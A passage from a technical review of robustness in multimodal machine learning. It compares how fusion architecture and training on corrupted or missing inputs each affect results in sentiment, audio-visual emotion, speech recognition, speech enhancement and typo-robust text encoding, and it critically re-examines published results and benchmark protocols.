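Kong and colleagues' text encoder, BERT, computes each word's features from the whole sentence, so masking features after this step leaves traces of the missing words in the remaining features. In a stricter test, they made a small change to the type of damage by deleting the words before encoding. RM-Net's macro-F1 fell from 0.606 to 0.581, while their complete system, which adds a fine-tuned text model, fell from 0.639 to 0.607. The complete system's lead shrank from 0.034 to 0.025.

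The clearest test of unseen severity comes from audio-visual data. Meng and Wei (2026), in *General Incomplete Multimodal Learning via Dynamic Quality Perception*, built a model called GIML that estimates how badly each modality is damaged. It represents each modality by a mean, intended to carry the meaning, and a variance, intended to reflect the damage. A small estimator converts the variance into a damage score, using the known amount of added damage as its training target. With two modalities and damage scores d₁ and d₂, the fusion weight of the first is

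2d₂² / (d₁² + d₂²).

Scores of 0.1 and 0.3 give weights of 1.8 and 0.2, the same nine-to-one ratio as inverse-variance weighting.

In the main experiments, half of the training examples had between 0% and 100% of the input masked, in steps of ten percentage points. For the unseen-severity test, Meng and Wei trained GIML and two competing methods, TMDC and T2DR, with only 20%, 40% and 60% masking, and tested them at 10%, 30%, 50% and 70%. They used CREMA-D, which contains clips of actors expressing six emotions, and Kinetics-Sounds, which covers 34 kinds of human action. In the table, the first number is accuracy after the main training and the second is accuracy after training on the three rates.

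| Test condition | GIML | TMDC | T2DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D, intact | 73.94 → 72.47 | 66.99 → 65.81 | 67.93 → 64.27 |
| CREMA-D, 50% of both masked | 67.80 → 66.17 | 61.69 → 61.40 | 62.69 → 61.16 |
| CREMA-D, 30% of audio and 70% of video | 62.93 → 65.68 | 57.23 → 58.60 | 59.89 → 58.52 |
| Kinetics-Sounds, intact | 69.51 → 69.94 | 60.40 → 58.11 | 62.73 → 58.32 |
| Kinetics-Sounds, 50% of both masked | 63.54 → 63.16 | 58.08 → 57.44 | 60.31 → 57.60 |
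| Kinetics-Sounds, 30% of audio and 70% of video | 61.68 → 61.80 | 56.75 → 55.70 | 59.03 → 53.31 |

GIML outperformed the other two methods at every unseen masking rate in the table. Training on fewer rates reduced its performance less than theirs on Kinetics-Sounds, but slightly more than either's on CREMA-D with half of both inputs masked. Only one unseen rate, 0.7, is above the training range. The others fall between or below the training rates, so the table mostly tests interpolation.

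GIML also leads on intact inputs. After training on three rates, it beat the better rival by 11.6 points on intact Kinetics-Sounds clips, but by only 6.1 with 30% of the audio and 70% of the video masked. The masking reduced GIML's accuracy more than it reduced either rival's. Meng and Wei do not report variation between seeds, and sampling error alone is about 1.7 points on CREMA-D's 744 test clips.

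An ablation with a type of noise not used in training gives better evidence for the design. Meng and Wei trained GIML on masking, with and without the module that separates meaning from damage, and tested both versions with Gaussian noise. With noise on both modalities, the module raised accuracy by 2.9 to 18.7 points across six conditions. On intact inputs, it added only 0.3 points on CREMA-D and 1.2 on Kinetics-Sounds. Both versions trained on masking, so the one without the module is an augmentation-only control, and the comparison favours the architecture on unseen damage.

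The individual numbers need checking, however. One result for noisy audio in Kinetics-Sounds is 34.89 in one table and 45.23 in another. On CREMA-D, GIML's accuracy rises from 54.08 to 61.82 when the video noise gets stronger and the audio noise stays the same. Repeating the experiments with several seeds would show whether the module's advantage on unfamiliar noise is as large as it looks.

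## Nineteen fusion methods rebuilt under one protocol

The models in the sentiment comparisons differed in tuning, checkpoint rules and perhaps training data, as well as in design. Rheude and colleagues removed most of these differences in a study first posted in December 2025. They rewrote 19 published multimodal methods in one code base and ran them on nine data sets, using the same encoders for every method on a given data set. Four data sets are medical, and five contain clips of people expressing emotions or opinions. The smallest is MOSI. The largest, UK Biobank, has 488,131 people and 23 modalities, including blood counts, grip strength and health records. Its task is to predict death within ten years.

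Only 11 of the 19 methods change the encoders, the fusion rule, the final layers or the handling of missing data. The other eight change how training balances the modalities, usually to keep a fast-learning modality from crowding out the rest.

### The baseline and the tuning

The simple baseline, SimBaMM, turns each modality into one or more vectors of equal length and feeds them all to a transformer, a network built from attention layers. A mask removes absent modalities from the attention step. For example, three modalities with equal scores each get a weight of 1/3, but if one is absent, the other two each get 1/2.

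Rheude and colleagues divided the people in each data set into five groups and tested on each group in turn, so no one appeared in both training and test data. They tuned the baseline with 500 trial runs and each other method with 100 more, starting from the network sizes that suited the baseline. This gives the baseline some advantage, although AUG did no better when they tuned it over its own full range, which they did for no other method.

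### What a 30% probability of winning means

The statistical comparison uses the difference in accuracy between two methods in each of the five test groups. Because the training sets overlap, the model sets the correlation between these differences to 1/5. It treats the average difference on each data set as a draw from a common distribution and predicts the difference on a new data set. A difference of at most 0.01 (one percentage point) counts as practical equivalence.

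The analysis generates thousands of plausible versions of the common distribution and counts each one toward the outcome it makes most likely. If a version gives equivalence a 50% chance, a win for the complex method 45% and a loss 5%, it counts entirely toward equivalence. The published probabilities are the shares of versions counted toward each outcome, and they are easily misread as the chances of each result on the next data set.

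The strongest method, Coupled Mamba, got 30% of the votes for a win over the baseline and 67% for equivalence. It led the baseline by an estimated 0.6 points on average (95% interval −0.6 to 2.1). The baseline got at least 95% of the votes against each of AUG, DGL and OMIB.

The conclusion that no method reliably beats the baseline depends on ignoring gains of less than a point. When differences within ±0.5 points count as ties, Coupled Mamba's share of winning votes rises to 64%, and with ±2 points it falls to 4%. A small advantage is therefore quite plausible, but on one medical data set, Coupled Mamba took 17 times as long as the baseline for each pass through the training data.

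The results on MOSI suggest that the shared training recipe didn't suit every data set. Text alone reached 40.8% seven-class accuracy, while the best multimodal method reached 35.8%. A multimodal network could match the text model by not using sound and video, so none of these networks trained as well as it could have. Equal scores on MOSI may partly reflect this shared training problem. On UK Biobank, combining inputs helped: the baseline's AUC was 0.796, compared with 0.756 for the best single modality.

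### When inputs are absent

Three of the 19 methods, IMDer, MMP and ShaSpec, were designed for missing modalities. To test them, Rheude and colleagues removed modalities at random when they created each split of the data. Every method trained with the same gaps, which satisfies matched exposure. But the gaps stayed the same in every pass, so an example missing its X-ray lacked it throughout training. BioSync's baseline improved when it trained on more varied damage, and some of these methods might also improve with more varied training.

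On a set of intensive-care records with X-rays, heart traces and laboratory tests, the methods performed similarly at all the missing rates tested. They differed more across the full set of results. IMDer, which reconstructs the features of absent modalities, outscored the version of SimBaMM with one vector per modality on seven of nine data sets. It led by 4.6 points on CREMA-D and 5.0 on MOSEI, though scores varied by about as much between test groups. The version of SimBaMM with more vectors could be run on six data sets and beat IMDer on three of them.

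The Bayesian tables leave out all three missing-data methods, so the 30% figure doesn't cover them. The evidence that a simple design is enough is therefore weaker for missing inputs than for complete ones. IMDer may have an advantage, but each training pass on the intensive-care records took about 14 times as long.

UK Biobank is already missing some data because many participants skipped some of the measurements. Most methods received zeros in place of the missing data, and several scored as well as the baseline, which used a mask. The best, MMPareto, reached 0.805.

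None of these experiments tests noise, blur or other partial damage. SimBaMM's mask excludes only inputs marked as absent, so a badly blurred X-ray still counts as available. Attention could learn to give such an image less weight, but the study provides no evidence on whether it would, or whether a gate would do better.

### How a 21-point lead disappeared

Rheude and colleagues examined AUG as a case study. In *Rethinking Multimodal Learning from the Perspective of Mitigating Classification Ability Disproportion*, Jiang, Huang and Yang (2025) designed AUG for data in which one modality is much more informative than another. During training, AUG adds small classifiers to the weaker modality, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Video is the weaker modality in CREMA-D, a dataset of acted emotion clips.

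The table compares accuracy in the original paper with accuracy under the corrected protocol.

| Model on CREMA-D | Original protocol | Corrected protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Video alone | 45.8 | 31.9 |
| Audio alone | 63.2 | 60.8 |
| Simple fusion (concatenation, then SimBaMM) | 63.6 | 67.2 |
| AUG | 85.2 | 61.1 |

Jiang and colleagues checked whether AUG scored higher merely because it had more parameters. They doubled the size of the video encoder in an ordinary fusion model, and the model's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 62.8%. This was a sensible control, but it couldn't reveal a problem with the data split, which all the models shared.

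Rheude and colleagues found two problems with the original study's data split. It had 6,698 training clips and 744 test clips but no validation set, and the original study used the test clips to choose its model. The same actors also appeared in the training and test clips, so a network could learn how particular people look when they are angry. Rheude and colleagues also note that the original study chose optimisers inconsistently across data sets. In their own comparison, they tuned every method under the same conditions.

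The overlap in actors seems to have mattered, because video alone lost 13.9 points under the corrected protocol while audio alone lost only 2.4. A method that strengthens the video classifier would gain the most from familiar faces. This is an inference, since no experiment removed only the overlap.

The official code for DGL and ARL had the same problem as AUG's. When Rheude and colleagues corrected it in the same way, DGL's accuracy fell from 77.5% to 67.3% and ARL's fell from 76.6% to 65.9%. Part of these drops may come from smaller training sets, since the new split used 60% of the clips for training and the old one used 90%.

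The original test of AUG with missing inputs used CREMA-D too. All the models trained on complete clips, so they had equal exposure to missing inputs. AUG's lead over ordinary fusion fell from 20.1 points with nothing missing to 7.7 at a missing rate of 50%, but the flawed split makes both leads unreliable. Meng and Wei's tests of GIML also used 744 CREMA-D test clips, so they may have the same flaw.

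### Early or late fusion

Averages over many data sets can hide cases where design matters. *Are Multimodal Transformers Robust to Missing Modality?* (Ma, Ren and colleagues, 2022) compares two versions of a transformer called ViLT, one that combines images and text from its first layer (early fusion) and one that combines them only in its last (late fusion). Both versions were trained on complete data, so the comparison is matched. The table shows their scores out of 100 before and after removing the text from 70% of the test examples.

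| Data set | Early fusion | Late fusion | Model trained on images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-IMDb (film genres) | 55.3 → 31.2 | 54.9 → 31.0 | 35.0 |
| Food-101 (dishes) | 91.9 → 65.9 | 91.8 → 69.1 | 71.5 |
| Hateful Memes | 70.2 → 60.2 | 64.5 → 57.8 | 56.3 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that the best fusion strategy depends on the data set. The table only modestly supports this. The two designs tied on MM-IMDb, and early fusion was already ahead on Hateful Memes with all the text present. Food-101 is the only data set where the two designs were equally good with all the text but performed differently once text was missing, and the paper doesn't report variation between seeds for it.

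Their proposed system adds two things. One is training on three tasks at once: classifying from both inputs, from the image alone and from the text alone. The other is an automatic search for the layer at which fusion should begin. With only 10% of the text available on MM-IMDb, the baseline scored 23.1, the new training alone 22.6, the search alone 17.3, and the two together 37.3. The interaction is therefore

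37.3 − 22.6 − 17.3 + 23.1 = 20.5 points.

In these runs, neither change helped without the other. But 37.3 is only slightly above the 35.0 of a model that never uses text, so most of the gain comes from recovering what the image alone could provide.

Ma and colleagues also trained an ordinary model with 70% of the text missing. This raised the score on MM-IMDb from 31.2 to 40.4, but on Food-101 the model trained this way scored 44.3, 27 points worse than using images alone. They concluded that such training doesn't work. The size of the Food-101 failure suggests that the training run went wrong, so it is weak evidence about the value of training with missing text.

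### Large robustness gains without a new architecture

McKinzie, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *On Robustness in Multimodal Learning*, report robustness improvements of 1.5 to 4 times from two interventions that change the training but not the architecture. The first, self-distillation, uses unlabelled examples that contain every modality. If the labelled data contain only video, the model's predictions from video become targets for its predictions from sound and text. The second averages the resulting parameters with those of a model whose pretrained encoders stayed fixed.

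The robustness measure is the worst score across the possible combinations of test modalities, averaged over the combinations used in training. On AudioSet, where the task is to identify sounds in videos, the two interventions together raised it from 13.8 to 22.8. Training was not matched, because self-distillation used 20,000 extra examples, but a control trained on about 100 times as many labelled examples reached only 18.2.

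Most of the improvement came on tests that used only modalities absent from the labelled training data, where the worst score rose from 13.0 to 24.3. On tests that lacked a modality included in training, as happens when a sensor fails, the worst score rose only from 23.6 to 24.1.

### Twenty-seven combinations of architecture and data

*Do More Modalities Always Help?* (Sui, Tan and colleagues, October 2026) provides stronger evidence that architecture matters. The researchers trained nine architectures on complete pairs of text and images from three data sets, then removed all the images at test time. They also trained a text-only version of each model. In 26 of the 27 combinations of architecture and data set, the multimodal model did best with both inputs but did worse than the text-only version when the images were removed.

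None of the models in the 27 combinations trained with missing images, so exposure was matched. Removing the images lowered F1 by an average of 4.74 points, with losses ranging from 0.08 to 20.29. The loss tended to be larger for cross-attention, in which each modality's features help select information from the other, than for gated fusion. The choice of design therefore affects how much performance a model trained on complete data loses when images are missing.

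Sui and colleagues also retrained three of the architectures on both complete and image-free inputs. For two of these architectures, the reported scores and gains can be combined into a two-by-two comparison of architecture and training on SNLI-VE, where the task is to judge whether an image supports a statement. The scores are for tests without images.

| Architecture | Trained on complete inputs | Also trained without images |
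|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention fusion | 66.4 | 79.9 |
| BLIP-2, a vision-language model | 70.6 | 75.1 |

Cross-attention trailed BLIP-2 by 4.3 points after training on complete inputs but led by 4.9 after retraining. Anyone who compared the two only before retraining would have picked the one that did worse afterward. The models have different encoders, so the reversal can't be attributed to the fusion rule alone.

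Retraining also beat the study's own method, which edits one layer of a trained model to make it more like the text-only version. The edit improved cross-attention by 8.1 points and BLIP-2 by almost nothing, while retraining improved them by 13.6 and 4.4. But the edit needs no further training of the multimodal model and barely changed the two models' scores on complete inputs, which retraining lowered by 0.9 and 0.5 points. Retraining used the same failure as the test, so its gains don't show how well the models would handle an image that is present but damaged.

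## Speech recognition from sound and lip movements

Audio-visual speech recognition produces a transcript from a speaker's voice and lip movements. Researchers usually score it by word error rate (WER). They count the words that a system substitutes, leaves out or adds, and divide by the number of words spoken:

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken.

*Scalable Frameworks for Real-World Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* (Kim, 2025) gives an example in which a system transcribes "there is no air so there is no sound" as "there was no heat so there was no sound". Three of the nine words are wrong, so the error rate is 33.3%. Lower rates are better, and the rate can exceed 100% if the system adds many words.

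The signal-to-noise ratio is 10 log₁₀(speech power / noise power), in decibels (dB). At 0 dB the speech and the noise are equally powerful, and at −5 dB the noise has about 3.2 times the power of the speech.

Lip video helps because acoustic noise doesn't affect it, and because sound and video are ambiguous in different ways. For example, "m" and "n" are easy to confuse by ear, but the lips close only for "m". Kim tested AV-HuBERT, a model pretrained on both sound and video, with damaged inputs. Its error rate was 35.8% from sound alone with babble (many people talking at once) in the background, 34.9% from lip video alone with objects and noise partly hiding the mouth, and 11.0% from both damaged inputs together. *MLLM-based Speech Recognition* (2025) reports that the relative benefit of lip movements keeps growing as the noise gets louder, whereas inputs that are not synchronised with the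 voice help most in moderate noise.

### Corrupted video and reliability scores

Most earlier systems were designed for clean video. In *Watch or Listen*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023) damaged both the audio and the video during training and proposed a new architecture, AV-RelScore. They used clips from BBC programmes (LRS2) and TED talks (LRS3).

Their recipe covers the mouth in 80% of clips. It divides a clip into up to three equal segments and, for 30% to 50% of each segment, pastes an everyday object such as a cup or a piece of fruit over the lips. It also blurs part of the video and adds random pixel noise, each with probability 0.3, and adds babble to the soundtrack at −5 to 20 dB.

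AV-RelScore first turns the sound and the video into features f, with the same number of time steps for each. A small convolutional network for each modality then computes a reliability score s between 0 and 1 for every feature at every time step. The model multiplies each feature by its score and adds the result to the original:

f′ = f + f × s = (1 + s)f.

A feature with a score of 0 therefore stays as it was, and one with a score of 1 doubles. The scores can favour one modality over the other by at most two to one, so they cannot remove a bad camera's input, whereas the gate that worked in BioSync could go down to zero. Any stronger suppression has to come from later layers.

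Next, the model places the audio and video frames end to end in one sequence and applies attention to all of them. This cross-modal attention lets the model use any video frame when processing an audio frame, and vice versa. The baseline, called Conformer after its network type, processes sound and video separately and joins them with a linear layer.

### What equal training leaves of the gain

Hong and colleagues reimplemented all the competing models under the same settings as their own model, so every model trained on the same kinds of degradation. The table shows error rates on LRS2 with objects, blur and noise added to the video and babble added to random stretches of the sound. The last column gives the −5 dB result on LRS3.

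| Model | Intact sound | 5 dB | 0 dB | −5 dB | LRS3, −5 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound alone | 4.17 | 5.57 | 8.26 | 17.58 | 12.95 |
| Lips alone | 69.61 | 69.61 | 69.61 | 69.61 | 71.52 |
| Conformer | 5.03 | 6.56 | 10.41 | 20.15 | 11.82 |
| V-CAFE | 4.69 | 5.66 | 7.78 | 14.07 | 10.04 |
| AV-RelScore | 4.25 | 5.45 | 6.95 | 13.36 | 9.41 |

At −5 dB on LRS2, AV-RelScore makes 6.79 fewer errors per hundred words than the Conformer baseline. Both models had equal training, so this difference is an effect of architecture. It equals Y(P,D) − Y(B,D) with the sign reversed, because a lower error rate is better. The effect is smaller on LRS3, at 2.41 points.

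In Hong and colleagues' own table, the Conformer baseline did worse than sound alone on LRS2 at every noise level, although it was trained on damaged video. This contradicts their statement that all the audio-visual models beat sound alone in strong noise. Training on damaged video was evidently not enough for this design to learn when to disregard the lips. V-CAFE, an older design that uses the video to filter noise out of the audio features, beat sound alone at 0 and −5 dB and finished only 0.71 points behind AV-RelScore.

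An ablation on LRS2 at −5 dB added the two new parts one at a time. Cross-modal attention lowered the Conformer baseline's error from 20.15% to 13.70%, and reliability scoring lowered it further, to 13.36%. Attention therefore accounts for 6.45 of the 6.79 points of improvement, or 95%, and reliability scoring, which gives the system its name, accounts for 0.34. The test set has about 1,200 utterances. If they average six words each, 0.34 points is about 24 words, and Hong and colleagues don't report how much results vary between training runs. They also didn't test reliability scoring without attention, where it might have helped more.

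In a few example clips, the visual score falls when an object covers the lips and rises again when the object moves away. The scores can track the damage without improving the transcript much if the attention layers already extract the same information from the features.

All of these tests use kinds of damage that were included in training. The architectural gain remains when the models are trained with the same augmentation, but the table doesn't show whether it extends to unfamiliar damage.

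### Before and after training on damaged video

In the same paper, Hong and colleagues first tested published versions of the Conformer and V-CAFE that had not been trained on damaged video. With intact sound, covering the lips and adding noise to the video raised the Conformer's error rate by 5.1 points and V-CAFE's by 4.7 points. After training on damaged video, their total error rates in this condition were 5.03% and 4.69%, less than the damage alone had added before.

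When both inputs were damaged, the published versions did worse than sound alone at every noise level. V-CAFE also did worse than the Conformer between −5 and 5 dB. Hong and colleagues suggest that a design that uses video to repair sound is at particular risk when the video is bad. Training on damaged video reversed the order, and V-CAFE led by 6.08 points at −5 dB on LRS2. Josi and colleagues also found that augmentation changed the ranking of designs for fusing ordinary and infrared images.

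The size of the change is less certain than its direction. The published models were already trained, so their training may differ from that of the reimplementations in other ways. The paper also cites a different source for the babble noise in each of the two experiments.

### Hands and pixelated faces

Kim's thesis includes and extends the speech work of Kim and colleagues. It covers tests on two types of damage that were absent from training, hands over the mouth and pixelated faces. Hands are the harder of the two because they cover a larger area than the objects pasted on in training and are similar in colour to the face. Pixelation was slightly easier for most models than the damage used in training, so unseen damage is not always harder.

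The proposed system, CAV2vec, has the same encoder as AV-HuBERT but adds a training stage between AV-HuBERT's pretraining and the final fine-tuning for transcription. In this stage, a "student" network receives damaged input and learns to predict the features that a "teacher" network computes from the clean version. The teacher is a slowly updated average of earlier versions of the student. The student has to predict the features of the clean sound from damaged video alone, and those of the clean video from damaged sound alone. The extra stage uses about 2% as much computing as AV-HuBERT's pretraining.

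Kim retrained six competing models, starting from their published weights or, where no weights were published, from a reimplementation. All six used the same decoder design and the same corrupted inputs for fine-tuning. The models were still not perfectly matched. RAVEn and BRAVEn, which have separate encoders for sound and video, were pretrained without noisy examples, and their error rates were roughly twice AV-HuBERT's or more. V-CAFE is a much smaller model. The comparison with AV-RelScore was fairer because Kim rebuilt its reliability modules on top of AV-HuBERT.

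The table compares three of the four models that share the AV-HuBERT encoder. The fourth, AV-data2vec, did slightly worse than AV-HuBERT in all six tests. Each figure is an average over four kinds of background noise and five noise levels from −10 to 10 dB.

| Test | AV-HuBERT | AV-RelScore | CAV2vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRS3, objects and noise (familiar) | 6.0 | 5.9 | 5.1 |
| LRS3, hands (new) | 6.2 | 6.1 | 5.2 |
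| LRS3, pixelation (new) | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.1 |
| LRS2, objects and noise (familiar) | 7.2 | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| LRS2, hands (new) | 7.3 | 7.7 | 6.4 |
| LRS2, pixelation (new) | 7.3 | 7.6 | 6.4 |

Comparing the first two columns nearly isolates the effect of reliability scoring. On LRS3 it gains at most 0.1 points, which agrees with the small effect in Hong and colleagues' ablation. On LRS2 it helps with the familiar damage but hurts with both new types. Most of the harm occurs in the loudest babble, where AV-RelScore's error rate with hands over the mouth is 34.3%, compared with 28.9% for AV-HuBERT. With pasted objects at the same noise level, the rates are almost equal, at 28.5% and 28.8%. Perhaps the reliability modules learned to recognise the particular objects in the training set. The difference could also be due to chance, since the tables don't report variation between runs. AV-RelScore did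 not perform consistently better, despite having 112 million extra parameters and 90,000 steps of fine-tuning instead of 60,000.

CAV2vec's lead is larger and holds for all six tests, but its extra training stage also gave it more damaged examples. As an augmentation-only control, Kim therefore trained AV-HuBERT on the same extra damaged data for the same number of steps, keeping its original training objective. On LRS3 with hands over the mouth, this lowered AV-HuBERT's error from 6.2% to 5.9%, while CAV2vec's error was 5.2%. Extra exposure accounts for 0.3 of the 1.0-point lead and the new objective for 0.7. With pixelation, the extra data made no difference, and CAV2vec still led by 0.7 points. When the hands test also replaced the background noise with new recordings from places such as parks and restaurants, the control's error was 5.1% and CAV2vec's was 4.3%.

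So most of the gain on unseen degradation remains when exposure to degradation during training is matched. This gain comes from the training method, since the network that transcribes the speech is the same in both cases.

The amount of damage also matters. By default, Kim corrupted 10% to 50% of each video and 30% to 50% of most soundtracks during the extra stage. Raising these shares to 50% and 70% cut the average error under familiar damage from 5.1% to 4.7% and left the error on clean sound about the same. This improvement was larger than any that reliability scoring produced in the tests on LRS3.

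### A new decoder on new noise

A later chapter of the thesis changes the architecture. Its model, MoHAVE, replaces the feed-forward layers of the decoder, which writes the text, with groups of small networks called experts. Each layer has four experts for sound and four for video. One router sets how much weight each group gets, and others select one expert within each group. An extra loss trains the first router to give more weight to the sound group when only sound is available and to the video group when only video is.

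Kim compared MoHAVE with an ordinary mixture of eight experts that has the same number of total and active parameters. With noisy sound on LRS3, the ordinary mixture had an error rate of 5.7% and MoHAVE 4.5%, so the gain doesn't come from size. But MoHAVE's error rate rose to 5.6% without the extra loss that pushes its two groups to specialise, so the structure is of little use without that training.

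MoHAVE's advantage also held with a new source of noise. Kim tested MoHAVE and AV-HuBERT on speech mixed with recordings from 18 real environments at −10 to 0 dB. The average error was 3.6% for MoHAVE and 4.1% for AV-HuBERT. The difference was largest in noisy places such as a cafeteria (6.4% against 8.6%), but MoHAVE did slightly worse in a washroom (1.8% against 1.6%).

The last chapter combines the new decoder with CAV2vec's training. This gives nearly a two-by-two comparison of decoder and training, but all four models were fine-tuned on damaged input, so the models without CAV2vec's training lack only that extra stage. The test again uses pasted objects and noise.

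| | Ordinary decoder | MoHAVE decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Without CAV2vec's extra training | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| With CAV2vec's extra training | 5.1 | 4.9 |

The extra training alone lowers the error by 0.9 points, and the new decoder alone lowers it by 1.0. Together they lower it by 1.1 instead of the 1.9 expected from independent gains, an interaction of −0.8 points. Kim describes the two contributions as complementary, but they seem to largely solve the same problem. For someone who already uses the extra training, adding the decoder doubles the model from 477 million parameters to one billion and lowers the error by another 0.2 points. Someone who can't do the extra training would gain more from the decoder.

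### Sound alone

Audio-only studies can separate the effects of architecture and training more easily because there is no second modality to compensate. In *MambAttention*, Kühne, Jensen and colleagues (2025) trained several architectures on one collection of noisy speech and tested them on two others. Their task is speech enhancement, which removes noise from a recording without transcribing it. Training only on clean speech wouldn't make sense for this task, so the study compares only architectures trained on noisy speech.

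The rivals included LSTM, xLSTM and Mamba networks, which read a sound step by step and carry forward a running summary. In Mamba, the summary h at step i is roughly

hᵢ = Aᵢhᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢxᵢ,

where xᵢ is the new input and A and B control how much the network keeps and adds. Earlier researchers suspected that details specific to the training recordings build up in this summary and cause errors on other recordings. Kühne and colleagues therefore put attention modules in front of the Mamba blocks. Attention compares all parts of the sound directly and does not rely on a running summary. They used the same attention weights across time and across frequency.

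The hybrid beat LSTM, xLSTM, Mamba and Conformer systems of similar complexity on every measure on both new collections. Adding the attention modules to the LSTM and xLSTM systems also improved them substantially on unfamiliar recordings, so the benefit doesn't depend on Mamba. Such differences between designs had not appeared on an older, easier benchmark whose test noise is close to its training noise. There, a well-configured LSTM had matched Conformer, Mamba and xLSTM systems.

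These tests used new speakers and recording conditions as well as new noise. Earlier work that Kühne and colleagues cite found that a mismatch in the speech causes the largest drop in performance, so the hybrid's advantage may come as much from handling new voices or microphones as from handling new noise. The same earlier work found that the newest models did best on familiar data but did worse than older systems on unfamiliar data, so tests on familiar data alone are a poor basis for choosing a design.

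Training has a clear effect in studies that include a clean-trained version of the model. *Normalise or condition?* (2026) tests a small network that recognises spoken commands over rotor noise from a drone that was not in its training data. It varies both the training noise and the front-end, the stage that turns sound into features, and concludes that training noise matters most. A model trained on clean speech recognised 98% of clean words, but only 61% at 0 dB and 16% at −15 dB. It also mistook every clip of pure rotor noise for a word. Training on ordinary background noise rather than rotor noise gave an accuracy of 72.4%. A front-end designed to normalise the noise floor made the clean-trained model worse. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Speech Command Recognition Models to Noise* (2025) likewise found that noise training reduced the gap between accuracy on clean and noisy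 speech to about a third of its size, on average across its models. Larger models in that study tended to be more accurate, but some smaller ones did better in noise.

### Why ready-made models can't settle the question

Benchmarks often test models that others have released, without retraining them. *AVROBUSTBENCH* (Maharana, Kushwaha and colleagues, 2025) does this for audio-visual event recognition, such as identifying a clip of a baby laughing. Each of its 15 corruptions has five severities and affects sound and picture together. Rain, for example, adds drops to the frames and the sound of a downpour to the audio. This is a more realistic test than adding independent noise to each input, because real causes often damage both at once.

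They chose models mainly by whether the code and trained weights were public. The table shows accuracy on VGGSound-2C, one of their four data sets, at the highest severity.

| Model | Parameters | Task-specific labels in training | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAVM | 199 million | Yes | 65.8 | 27.4 |
| CAV-MAE | 191 million | Yes | 65.5 | 35.5 |
| EquiAV | 173 million | Yes | 61.9 | 33.8 |
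| AudioCLIP | 134 million | No | 26.8 | 11.1 |
| ImageBind | 1.2 billion | No | 28.2 | 10.3 |
| Wav2CLIP | 314 million | No | 24.3 | 5.0 |

UAVM and CAV-MAE are almost the same size and equally accurate on clean clips, but CAV-MAE is 8.1 points better on corrupted ones. Its design may not explain the gap, because its pretraining also included masked modelling, in which a network reconstructs hidden parts of its input. This resembles practice with missing data. Each model appears with only one design and one training history, so no two rows differ only in design.

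Pretraining can easily produce differences of this size. In Kim's thesis, the same AV-data2vec architecture had an error rate of 11.1% when hands covered the speaker's mouth if trained from random parameters, and 6.5% if trained from a pretrained encoder. Kim also tested Whisper, a widely used sound-only recogniser, on damaged LRS2 clips, where its error rate was 25.8%, compared with 13.6% for the combined CAV2vec and MoHAVE system. Kim attributes that system's robustness partly to training on the same kind of corruption as in the test.

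Absolute robustness, one of Maharana and colleagues' measures, is also difficult to interpret because a weak model can score well on it. It equals one minus a hundredth of the points lost to corruption. On AudioSet, Wav2CLIP gets the best value, 0.98, because it scores only 3.1 on clean clips and so has few points to lose. CAV-MAE gets 0.82, even though it scores 32.0 on corrupted clips and Wav2CLIP scores 1.7.

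The benchmark does help someone choose among the released models, because it shows which is likely to perform best under such damage. Finding out why CAV-MAE beats UAVM would require pretraining both designs on the same clips with the same objective, then fine-tuning each with and without corrupted examples.

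## Misspelled and scrambled text: invariant encoders against noise training

The sentiment studies erased words but didn't misspell them. Misspelling is a separate problem because a small change to the text can cause a large change in a model's input. Most text encoders read tokens rather than letters. A tokeniser splits the text into these tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and the encoder looks up a learned vector for each one. *ByT5* (Xue, Barua and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "doghouse", which a tokeniser might split into "dog" and "house".

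*How Robust Are Character-Based Word Embeddings in Tagging and MT* (Heigold, Neumann and van Genabith, 2017) shows that rearranging a word's letters changes the tokens it is split into. "Used" is one token, but "uesd" becomes "u", "es" and "d". "Purchase" splits into "purcha" and "se", while "pchasure" splits into "p", "cha" and "sure". The encoder therefore receives vectors that it learned mostly from other words. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) found that across five families of tokeniser, replacing one character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, whereas deleting a whole word changed only 1.0 to 1.7. According to *TokSuite* (2025), tokenisers that keep whole words as single tokens tend to be more vulnerable, because one wrong letter breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces.

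Three kinds of encoder avoid this. A character-level encoder has one vector per character. A byte-level encoder reads the bytes that store the text, each of which has only 256 possible values. A pixel-based encoder, such as PIXEL from *Language Modelling with Pixels* (2022), reads an image of the text in small patches. With all three, a typo changes only a small part of the input. Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026) added typos at a rate of 40% in *Beyond Clean Accuracy*. The input of BERT, a standard token-based encoder, grew by about 30%, while PIXEL's shrank by about 1%. But these encoders solve only part of the problem, because the network still receives the wrong letters and has to work out that "uesd" means "used".

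### An encoder that ignores letter order

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, compared an invariant encoder with training on noisy text. They tested systems that translated TED talks from French, German and Czech into English, and scored the output with BLEU, which measures, from 0 to 100, how closely a translation matches a human one.

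Reading characters gave little protection by itself. When one pair of neighbouring letters was swapped in each longer German word, a token-based system trained on clean text fell from 34.2 to 3.4. Two character-based systems fell from 30.0 to 5.7 and from 34.8 to 9.3. The second character-based system, charCNN, builds each word's vector with filters that span six letters. The filters learn particular letter sequences, and swapping letters breaks those sequences.

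Belinkov and Bisk therefore built meanChar, which represents a word of n letters by the average of their vectors:

word vector = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / n.

The order of the letters has no effect on an average, so "noise" and "iones" get the same vector. Averaging also discards useful information, such as the difference between the French words "chien" (dog) and "niche" (kennel).

The table shows BLEU scores for French. "Middle" scrambling keeps the first and last letters in place, and "full" scrambling can move any letter. A wrong key replaces one letter per word with its neighbour on the keyboard. The natural errors come from corrections in Wikipedia's edit history.

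| Model and training text | Clean | Swap | Middle | Full | Wrong key | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| meanChar, clean | 34.3 | 34.3 | 34.3 | 34.3 | 4.3 | 12.6 |
| charCNN, clean | 42.5 | 10.5 | 9.7 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| charCNN, swap | 39.0 | 42.6 | 33.6 | 2.7 | 4.9 | 16.4 |
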